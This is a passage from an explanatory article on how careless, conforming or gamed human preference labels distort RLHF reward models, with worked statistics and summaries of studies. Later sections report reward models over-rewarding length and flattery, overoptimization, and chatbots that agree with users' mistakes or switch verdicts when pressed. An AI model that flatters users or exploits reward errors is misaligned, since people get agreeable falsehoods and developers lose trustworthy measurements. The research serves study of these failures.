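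According to her, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". She said the guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to enforce them consistently, so the raters in a meeting might not have been able to settle the dispute by consulting them. A colleague said he had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics despite knowing nothing about either. A rater in his position would have little basis for disagreeing with a confident partner, whether or not the partner knew more.

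Casilli told Bansal that discussion can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the group. The meetings can help when one rater points out something the other overlooked. But if one rater merely gives in, the record contains two matching labels that reflect only one opinion. In the earlier example, matching labels are right 90% of the time if the raters chose them independently, but only 75% of the time if one rater adopted the other's answer. The developer can't tell these cases apart unless the vendor keeps the original answers.

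This account comes from one anonymous worker, and neither the Guardian nor GlobalLogic has published figures on how often meetings changed an answer. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and don't directly affect its models. If so, labels that raters changed under pressure would distort Google's measurements more than its training data.

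There is even less evidence from rubric work. No published study appears to have measured whether raters write or apply rubrics to please reviewers, or how often raters win disputes with reviewers. Raters do have a motive to please them. For the question about cooked rice, a reviewer can see at a glance whether an answer mentions a time limit, but has to look up whether the limit is right. A rater who wants her rubric accepted quickly may therefore require only that the answer mention a limit. Two graders will agree on that criterion almost every time, even though an answer that recommends two weeks would meet it.

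### Who the filter removes

Agreement filters can also remove the best raters. A rater who is always right matches her peers only when they are right, so her agreement score can't exceed their accuracy. Suppose that on 70% of pairs, ordinary raters are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, but that on the other 30%, they fall for a confidently stated error 80% of the time. The perfect rater agrees with them 69% of the time, but they agree with each other 78% of the time because they tend to fall for the same errors. At these accuracy rates, the perfect rater scores lower than ordinary raters whenever more than about one pair in seven contains such an error.

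Adding more raters wouldn't solve this, because most of them would make the same errors. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* makes the same point about systematic bias in crowdwork in general. Some payment schemes are designed to correct for this bias, including Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004) to remove the advantage of siding with the consensus.

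Raters with unusual tastes have the same problem as the perfect rater, even though neither they nor their colleagues are wrong. If 80% of raters prefer detailed answers and 20% prefer short ones, a rater in the minority will agree with only about one colleague in five on pairs that differ mainly in length. Once the vendor has dismissed its lowest scorers, the labels will make it look as if everyone likes detail. For data used to test models, Korn and Welty (2026) try to capture disagreement instead. *Building better AI benchmarks* describes their framework, developed at Google Research, for deciding how many raters should judge each item.

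Some tasks do call for uniform answers. In April 2025, according to a document seen by the Guardian, GlobalLogic told raters that a model doesn't violate safety rules by repeating hateful language that the user wrote first. If a rater who thinks this is a bad rule marks such replies as violations while her colleagues follow the guideline, the developer gets labels that reflect two different policies. Her low agreement score would correctly show that she isn't applying the rule. But low agreement could also mean that the rule is unclear, if careful raters keep reading it in different ways. The same rater could disagree with her colleagues just as often about which of two permitted replies is more helpful, without making any mistake.

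## How can gaming be told from honest disagreement?

Low agreement between raters is weak evidence of gaming, because careful people with no incentive to game a metric also disagree often. Two people choosing at random between two summaries would agree 50% of the time. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and the raters they hired agreed with each other 72% of the time.

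### What counts as normal agreement

Later figures are similar. Raters on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A second group from the same vendors, who hadn't taken the project's screening test, agreed on 77.3%. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic reported that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time.

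Experts with plenty of time don't agree much more often. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, experts spent an average of over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing pairs of research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, and they agreed more about law than about the arts.

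Agreement depends heavily on the question. In *MKA* (2026), a Google DeepMind test of AI on professional tasks, experts checked work against factual criteria, such as whether a computed value was right, and agreed 99.8% of the time. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that agreement fell when the systems being compared were close in quality. Combining two questions into one also seems to lower agreement. Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65% of the time on an overall preference, but 69% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately.

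A vendor needs a baseline from careful people judging the same items. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing among four texts, where guessing would give 25%. Raters from Scale AI matched the researchers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. The difficulty of the choice can't explain the whole gap, but misunderstood instructions, low effort or gaming could.

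An agreement rate is hard to interpret by itself, as the two InstructGPT figures show. If 9% of the first group had clicked at random and the rest had agreed 77.3% of the time, like the second group, the first group's overall rate would have been the observed 72.6%. Nothing suggests that this happened, and a harder set of items could have lowered the rate by the same amount.

### A suspicious pattern with an honest cause

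Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and used the same detailed scales. Even so, differences between the responses accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in their ratings, depending on which quality they were judging. Responses about suicide and self-harm were among those they disagreed on most.

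One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5 for making the chatbot's limits clear. In an interview, the psychiatrist explained that a response earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and few did. A colleague was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When that colleague gave a 4, the stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 in 96% of cases. A vendor could easily mistake the stricter psychiatrist's scores for those of someone clicking the same button to save time.

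A vendor could check whether a rater is applying the stricter rule by seeing whether the responses that scored higher tend to contain the reminder. If the rater is clicking 2 to save time, the exceptions will follow no such rule. Three psychiatrists can't show how common this is among raters, but their ratings show that a steady, lopsided pattern can come from a standard the rater has thought through.

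### Preferences that won't hold still

Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. "Slightly better" choices were less stable than "much better" ones. A rater who picks one answer 80% of the time will match her earlier choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Two raters who both pick that answer 80% of the time would match each other just as often, so much of the disagreement between raters could come from each rater's own inconsistency.

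In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings express no settled preference. They draw on survey research since the 1960s, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Wu's participants defended choices they hadn't made, which is consistent with this argument.

In PRISM, a collection of scored chatbot conversations, they found that the same rater's scores for two near-identical items differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, reported in their appendix, the figure is about 55%, so it depends on which pairs one counts.

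They also used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were. Here the rate was 36%, but some of the paired requests differed in ways that deserved different scores. For three pairs that differed only in wording, 17% of the score gaps exceeded 30 points. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

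Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 PRISM cases in which the same rater had scored the same exchange differently. They judged that 25 involved no real preference. In one, a rater gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. But a rater who was rushing could also have produced those scores. The researchers answer that inconsistency also appears among people who pass attention checks and varies with content. Neither point rules out gaming, since a rater can recognize attention checks and take shortcuts only on the dullest items.

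According to their abstract, filtering out the least consistent raters flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but the appendix supports smaller effects. The researchers split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then simulated majority votes among five raters at a time. Using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half flipped 11 verdicts, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much.

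The consistency measure behind this split is also doubtful. It compares how widely a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how widely they vary across random sets of prompts. But Li and colleagues built their prompts to range from harmless to dangerous. A rater who carefully separates mild requests about children from dangerous ones can therefore look less consistent than one who rates everything on the subject as harmful. This might partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm scores.

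Some differences in harm ratings follow people's backgrounds. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while more educated people gave lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation by themselves and 7% in combination. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a vendor couldn't screen out inconsistency by recruiting different people.

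### Strain without intent

A rater's judgment may also change with her working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under prolonged psychological strain come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer. A pair that would have split 50–50 now splits 53–47 in favor of that answer, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the shift.

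These numbers are illustrative, and the paper contains no data from raters. Most of the evidence it cites about strain comes from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive material, rather than from preference ranking. One of its five predictions is that the longer raters work with distressing content, the more they will prefer validating answers. Testing that would require records that only vendors and developers have.

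The other predictions are about how trained models behave. A proposed pilot would check whether certain measures of emotional language work on three public versions of one model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the pilot wouldn't show whether raters' state had any effect.

If the hypothesis is right, a strained rater can give distorted labels without trying to earn more. But strain and gaming may also reinforce each other, because careful reading takes more effort late in a hard shift, which makes a shortcut more tempting.

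### Whose judgment is the developer buying?

Whether a label is bad depends partly on the rater's role, so even a complete record of her reasons wouldn't settle it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence, either about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they can have the authority to decide, as representatives of the public, how a model should behave.

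A rater who likes short answers might pick a long one because she expects others to pick it. If she is standing in for designers who want detail, predicting their choice is her job. If the developer wants evidence about how long rice keeps, other people's taste for long answers is irrelevant. If she is there to represent the public, the developer needed her own opinion, and she has withheld it.

The right checks also depend on the raters' role. Coyne argues that gold questions written by the designers suit raters who extend the designers' judgment. Agreement scores suit those raters too, as well as raters who provide evidence about facts. Coyne would use neither check for raters who report the public's preferences or exercise authority, because their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn.

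Coyne places InstructGPT in the first category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's 2022 project, which mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, belongs in the evidence category. Its 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers therefore isn't simply a worse result than InstructGPT's 73%.

Raters often have to guess whose standards to apply. InstructGPT's raters were asked to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions didn't make clear whether to judge this by the company's standards, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests that this vagueness may partly explain low agreement. It also makes accusations of gaming harder to justify, because a rater who tries to guess what her reviewer wants may honestly believe that this is the task.

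### Signs in the records

Showing a rater the same pair twice is a simple way to catch random clicking. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That may be too few for close pairs. With 20 repeats and a pass mark of 12 matches, a quarter of random clickers would pass, and 16% of careful raters who repeat their own choice 68% of the time on average would fail. With 100 repeats and a pass mark of 59, about 4% of the random clickers would pass and about 2% of the careful raters would fail.

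*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calculates that giving a rater the same question twice can reveal more about her effort than comparing her answers with an expert's, especially when the options are close. The result assumes that a committed rater will usually repeat her choice, which is more realistic for some questions than others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were, and their scores moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale when they saw a pair again in reverse order.

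A rater with low self-agreement may be honest but have no strong preference. High self-agreement doesn't show that a rater is honest, because one who always picks the answer on the left will match herself perfectly unless the answers swap sides, and one who always picks the longer answer will match herself even if they do.

Working time is most revealing when it stays the same across different tasks. A careful rater should need longer for two contracts than for two jokes, so identical times suggest that she is pacing her work to the clock. But the timer may not record unpaid preparation, as happened with some of the Spinoff editor's colleagues.

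A change in behavior when the vendor changes pay or audits is stronger evidence, because it links the labels to money. If raters start choosing the longer answer more often in the week they move to per-task pay, they may be taking a shortcut, but the vendor may also have introduced a new rubric or a new version of the model that week. Careful raters may also have quit over the new rates, which would change the average even if those who stayed behaved the same. Comparing the same raters before and after the change rules out only this last explanation. The effect of more frequent audits is harder to interpret, since agreement can rise if raters read more carefully or if they try harder to please reviewers.

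Errors that several raters share can point to copying from a language model. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two AI judges gave exactly the same verdict on research ideas 82% of the time, compared with 44% for two people. Most of the gap involved ties, since pairs of either kind rarely chose opposite sides. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found a similar contrast in judgments of how significant review comments were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of AI systems scored 0.83 to 0.88 and pairs of scientists scored 0.44.

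Honest raters can share errors too, because they had the same training, believed the same confidently stated falsehood or talked to each other. Agreement among the OpenAI researchers who compared summaries rose to about 95% when they discussed the pairs. Shared errors are therefore more suspicious when they match mistakes peculiar to one model, and when the raters could not confer.

### The experiment that would isolate gaming

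We can't fully separate these causes using ordinary records, because vendors don't change pay at random. The experiments described earlier assigned pay rules at random, but for small tasks such as finding typos. A version for preference labels would have the same raters work under several pay rules in random order, with pairs drawn from the same pool under every rule.

One experiment would pay raters by the hour or by the task, with or without an agreement score that affects their future work. The vendor would set the rates so that a careful rater earned about the same under all four combinations. Some pairs of answers would differ only in matters of taste. In others, the more attractive answer would contain an error that specialists had confirmed but most raters miss. Some pairs would appear again later with the answers' positions swapped.

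After each period, the researchers would ask raters about a sample of the pairs again, for a flat fee and with no effect on their standing. If a rater now points out an error that she didn't report when she was scored on agreement, she may have hidden it. Raters will also notice errors on a second look that they had missed the first time, so the researchers would compare how often raters point out new errors with and without the agreement score.

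| Cause | Effect of changing the rules | Answers to repeated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming to raise a score | Agreement scoring reduces reports of errors that most raters miss | Often stable |
| Random clicking for speed | More common under per-task pay | Close to chance |
| Different tastes or standards | Little | Stable |
| No settled preference | Little on pairs with a confirmed error | Unstable under every rule |
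| Strain | Little, but choices shift with hours worked and distressing content | Drift during a shift |
| Lack of knowledge | Little | Same mistake each time |

Response pairs with a confirmed error are the most useful for telling gaming from honest disagreement. On a question of taste, a rater with no real preference might choose what she expects most raters to choose once agreement is rewarded, without hiding any judgment of her own. A developer that wants raters' own tastes could usefully compare the choices they make with and without an agreement score.

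Such an experiment needn't be large. Suppose raters report 40% of the confirmed errors when agreement doesn't count and 30% when it does. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 360 judgments under each rule if all judgments were independent. If each rater makes 20 of these judgments and they have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the standard correction multiplies the number by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to roughly 1,030 judgments, or 52 raters, per rule. Having every rater work under every rule should reduce that number.

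The result would show how much the rules change labels, but not whether raters meant to cheat. People may start to see what they are paid to find, as Mao and colleagues suggested about workers paid for each dip they marked. Habits formed under one rule could carry over to the next, so the periods would need gaps between them. Raters who knew about the experiment might behave better than usual, so it would be better to run it within ordinary work, with raters giving general consent in advance. The vendor would also have to confirm who was using each account.

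## What do gamed labels do to a reward model?

A preference label doesn't record why a rater made a choice, so the effect of gaming on a reward model depends only on the pattern of the labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that annotation errors can be random, varying unpredictably from item to item, or systematic, pushing labels in a consistent direction. Either kind can bias results even when accuracy and agreement are high. Gaming produces both kinds of error, and raters who copy from the same language model also share their errors.

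### Labels chosen at random

Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B, but a share e of all labels come from raters who choose at random. The share of labels in favor of A is then

recorded share = 0.8 × (1 − e) + 0.5 × e

If e is 40%, the recorded share is 68%, and the score gap under the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. A still gets the higher score, and would as long as some raters read the answers, because random clickers split their labels evenly.

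Random labels mainly increase the number of labels a developer needs, especially for close pairs. If 55% of careful raters prefer response A, but 40% of all labels are random, A's recorded share falls to 53%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the majority with a standard statistical test, a developer would need about 780 labels from careful raters, but about 2,180 from the mixed group, 2.8 times as many. Developers don't collect 2,000 labels for one pair, but a reward model does something similar when it combines information from many similar pairs.

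Random labels also shrink the strongest preferences most. If 99% of careful raters prefer a safe reply to one that encourages self-harm, the recorded share falls to 79% when 40% of labels are random. The gap between the two replies' rewards then falls from 4.60 to 1.35, so the reward model still scores the safe reply higher, but only moderately.

### Labels that lean one way

Suppose only 30% of careful raters prefer the longer answer in a pair, but a share e of the labels come from raters who always choose the longer one, perhaps because they have no time to read both. The longer answer then gets 0.3 × (1 − e) + e of the labels, which passes 50% once e exceeds about 29%. The table compares these raters with random clickers.

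| Share of careless labels | Shorter answer's share, random clickers | Score gap | Shorter answer's share, always-longer raters | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.75 | 63% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 66% | 0.66 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 30% | 64% | 0.58 | 49% | −0.04 |
| 40% | 62% | 0.49 | 42% | −0.32 |

A negative gap means the reward model learns to score the longer answer higher. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only reinforce the wrong order.

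Far fewer gamed labels are needed to change the winner when careful raters are closely split. If 45% of careful raters prefer the longer answer, it wins once about 9% of all labels come from raters who always choose the longer answer. If only 10% of careful raters prefer it, that share must reach about 44%.

### Labels copied from a language model

Raters who copy a chatbot's choices favor whatever it picks, which may not track length or any other obvious feature. Suppose a share p of careful raters prefer response A, but the chatbot picks response B and raters copy a share c of all labels from it. A's recorded share falls to p × (1 − c), so most labels favor B once c exceeds 1 − 0.5/p. That threshold is 37.5% when 80% of careful raters prefer A, and 17% when 60% do. If raters copied a third of all labels, roughly the rate researchers found in short writing tasks, most labels would favor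 B whenever fewer than 75% of careful raters preferred A.

When the chatbot's choice matches the majority's, copying it exaggerates the majority's preference. If a third of the labels are copied, an 80% preference becomes 87%, and the reward gap grows from 1.39 to 1.87. The data would look cleaner than data from careful raters, even though a third of the labels involved no human judgment.

Adding raters normally helps because their individual mistakes cancel out, but additional copiers only repeat the mistakes already in the data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula from survey statistics,

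effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of raters, n the size of each group that works under the same conditions, and ρ the correlation within a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the labels are only as informative as those of 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is an illustrative value, and nobody has measured the real correlation among preference raters. Correlation alone makes an average less precise. The average goes wrong when the shared errors also lean the same way, as they do when raters copy one chatbot.

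Using different chatbots helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. On a second set of questions with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

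This makes majority votes less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

These tests had answer keys and usually several wrong options. A preference label has only two options, so two raters who are both wrong about a pair always agree, which makes it important how often they are wrong about the same pairs. The simulations by Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest that raters' errors overlap on subjective labels too, but how much they overlap on commercial projects is unknown.

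### What happens when researchers corrupt the labels

Random error does surprisingly little damage until there is a lot of it. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model in place of a perfectly reliable rater to compare summaries and chatbot replies written by a smaller model. They corrupted a chosen share of the large model's labels, trained the smaller model on them, and used the large model to measure how often the new answers beat the old ones.

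The noise rate is the share of labels that point the wrong way. Since a coin flip is wrong half the time, a 20% noise rate is equivalent to 40% of labels being random clicks. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, each additional 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the equivalent of nine in ten raters clicking at random, training still made the model better more often than worse, but at 50% it made the model worse.

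Gao, Alon and Metzler found that three kinds of noise did similar harm: reversing labels at random, making close pairs noisier, and adding random errors to each answer's score. None of them favored long, confident or flattering answers, so the result doesn't extend to systematic error.

A later experiment also found that reward models can still learn from labels with random noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger reward model, then used each model to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The improvement over an average answer grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 12%.

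Wasted labels therefore do less harm than one might expect. If 40% random clicking has the same effect as cutting 100,000 labels to 36,000, the loss is about 5% by the same formula. Aouad and colleagues found that the curve kept its shape when noise changed 33.6% of the labels, but this doesn't show that the gains stayed as large, and the labels again came from a model instead of people.

The usual test of a reward model can miss the damage. Wu, whose participants failed to notice most swaps between their chosen and rejected answers, also ran an experiment on reward models with 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Wu reversed up to half of the labels at random, trained two kinds of reward model, and tested them on 8,552 untouched pairs.

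| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy on test pairs, smaller model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster than accuracy. It halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the 86-million-parameter model and when 33% were reversed for the 2-billion-parameter model. The Bradley–Terry model predicts halving at 25% for close pairs, so both results are plausible.

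The change in accuracy also understates how many verdicts change. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model preferred a different answer than the clean version did on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6% of verdicts went from right to wrong and about 5% went from wrong to right. Some of these changes may reflect the instability of a weak model, since the clean version was right only about two thirds of the time.

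The harm depended as much on which labels were wrong as on how many. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the reward model lost nearly all of its signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal largely intact. If raters take most of their shortcuts on difficult comparisons, an average error rate will understate the harm.

Random error can even strengthen a systematic bias. In Wu's reward model trained on clean labels, the correlation between score and answer length was 0.16. It rose to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were reversed. At 50%, the labels contained no information, but the model still tended to rank longer answers higher. It seems to have relied on length because length is easy to detect and there was little else to learn from.

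Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. According to the clean reward model, the answers chosen by the model trained on 50% reversed labels were no better than random picks. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

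A statistical comparison of five clean and five corrupted models detected corruption even when only 10% of labels were reversed, but developers rarely have a clean set to compare against. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, but this isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because Wu made the swaps on purpose, which real rating platforms don't do.

### How training magnifies an error

A reward model that is slightly wrong on average can become badly wrong on the answers it scores highest, because training pushes the chatbot toward those answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this by treating one large reward model as the true standard. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimized chatbots against the smaller models. At first both scores rose, but eventually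 the large model's score fell while the smaller model's kept rising, which is called overoptimization.

When the smaller reward model picks the best of n answers, the true score follows

true improvement = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the choice has moved the chatbot from its original behavior, a is the initial rate of improvement, and b reflects the growing harm from the reward model's errors. The true score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the improvement is gone at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak.

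The researchers always labeled the truly better answer as preferred, so overoptimization occurs even without gaming. Gamed labels add to the errors that training can exploit, and the kind of error matters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that if a reward model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

expected true gain = measured gain × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true scores and N that of the noise. With equal variances, half of the measured gain would be real. Progress would be slower than it looked but would never reverse, so something other than simple noise must explain the fall they observed.

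Gamed labels that lean in one direction can do more harm. Suppose careful raters are evenly split between long and short answers on a set of prompts, but 6% of the labels come from raters who always choose the longer one. The longer answers' share rises to 53%, and the score gap to 0.12. If the chatbot originally wrote long and short answers equally often, ideal training would multiply the odds of a long answer by exp(0.12/β), where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Long answers would then make up 77% of the total with β at 0.1, and 95% with β at 0.04. Real training stops short of this ideal, but it moves in the same direction.

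In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three sets of preference data, including 19,600 human comparisons of answers to questions (WebGPT). Raters chose the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, but the scores of a reward model trained on them had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. Training a chatbot against that reward model raised its average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the increase in reward remained.

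Length explained a smaller share for a set of artificial conversations (27%) and for technical questions (53%). To test the effect of length alone, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On the WebGPT questions, the resulting chatbot beat the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. Language models judged these comparisons and may be biased toward longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot produced longer text and won only 48% of the time.

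Reward models seem to give too much weight to length because it is easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models' confidence was low on most training pairs. Where it was high, the models usually scored the longer answer higher, even when the raters had chosen the shorter one. On the technical questions, balancing the data so that preferred answers were not longer than rejected ones removed the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting chatbot wrote shorter, better answers. This suggests that the labels were one cause of the length bias, although balancing didn't work on every one of the three datasets.

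If careful raters chose the longer answer half the time, it would take only about 11% of labels coming from people who always chose it to raise the overall rate to 55.7%. A mild preference for detail among careful raters could also produce that rate.

Later work found the same pattern for other surface features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon, or more like lists, while trying to keep everything else the same. They then compared four reward models' choices with people's. On average, these features correlated at 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models and three chatbots acting as judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall.

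The preferences in the training data were milder. When only one of two answers used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, yet on the rewritten pairs the reward models disagreed with people about jargon more than half the time. Raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time, but the reward models' strong preference for lists largely matched people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training examples in which the wordier, vaguer or more flattering version was the rejected one. Disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, so the labels again explained part of the bias, but not all.

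Agreement with the user is probably the most worrying of these features, because rewarding it can mean rewarding falsehoods. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models on prompts in which a user stated a mistaken belief. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it for each prompt. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from a larger set, agreement with the user rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

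They also prove that, under light training, the direction of change depends on whether agreeing answers score higher on average. Strong preferences count for more than weak ones in that average, so random clicking can change the direction. Suppose a chatbot agrees with the user half the time on each of ten prompts. On nine, 60% of careful raters prefer the agreeing answer, while on the tenth, 98% reject it as dangerous. If the reward model fits these splits exactly, the agreeing answer scores 3.89 lower on the tenth prompt and a combined 3.65 higher on the other nine, so light training makes the chatbot agree slightly less overall. Making 20% of the labels random reverses none of these preferences, but it shrinks the strongest one most. The differences become 2.03 lower and 2.90 higher, and the same training makes the chatbot agree more.

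### When ChatGPT rates ChatGPT

When a rater on an OpenAI project pastes responses into ChatGPT to have them judged, the model is rating its own answers or those of a closely related model. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own answers higher than other judges would. It matters most when the comparison includes answers from another source, such as a rival chatbot or a person. If every response comes from ChatGPT, as on Project Lily, a general preference for ChatGPT's answers doesn't favor one response over another.

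Shared mistakes are a problem in both situations. Kim and colleagues used leading models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. If ChatGPT says that cooked rice keeps for two weeks, a rater who copies its verdict will confirm an error that a person might have caught.

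Labels copied from a chatbot can also pass on its preferences to the reward model. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three leading chatbots of early 2025 chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The person asking can also sway a chatbot's choice. Wu had language models choose between two answers, then told them the other one was much better. Across thirteen models, the median rate of switching was 91%. So if a rater tells a chatbot which answer she prefers and asks whether it agrees, it may simply repeat her opinion and add a convincing reason.

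Labels copied from a chatbot can hide differences in what people prefer. If 20% of people prefer short answers but the chatbot always chooses detailed ones, the copied labels reduce that minority's influence, and training then pushes the next model further toward one style. The text a model generates can also lose variety. Kim and colleagues cite research in which a model's code varied less than the code it had learned from, and even less after RLHF.

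Model collapse is a more severe loss that can occur when each generation of a model learns from text written by the one before. Rare material disappears first. If 1% of answers take an unusual approach, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a model trained only on that sample would have no example of the approach to learn from. The risk applies mainly when raters submit machine-written example answers or prompts, because a preference label adds no new text to the training data. It also depends on machine text replacing human text over several generations, so a developer that keeps its older human-written data and adds to it faces much less risk.

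A developer can't correct for a model's biases if it doesn't know which labels raters copied from that model, even when those labels are more accurate than the ones hurried raters would have chosen themselves.

### Does the damage reach released models?

Ordinary carelessness probably does little harm, because the noise experiments show that training can tolerate a lot of random error. In Wu's test, the larger reward model tolerated about twice as many reversed labels as the smaller one, and commercial reward models are often larger still. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the reward models scored corrections higher than the user's mistake on most prompts, and choosing among answers to those prompts with a reward model reduced agreement with the mistake. But across all the prompts, a chatbot trained with RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version without that training.

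Developers and vendors also filter their data, and Gao, Alon and Metzler found that selecting data by a model's confidence reduced the harm from some kinds of noise. But filters work best against random errors, which do the least damage. Raters who always pick the longer answer or copy the same chatbot can pass checks on consistency and agreement. Filtering may therefore remove the random clickers and leave the remaining labels more biased.

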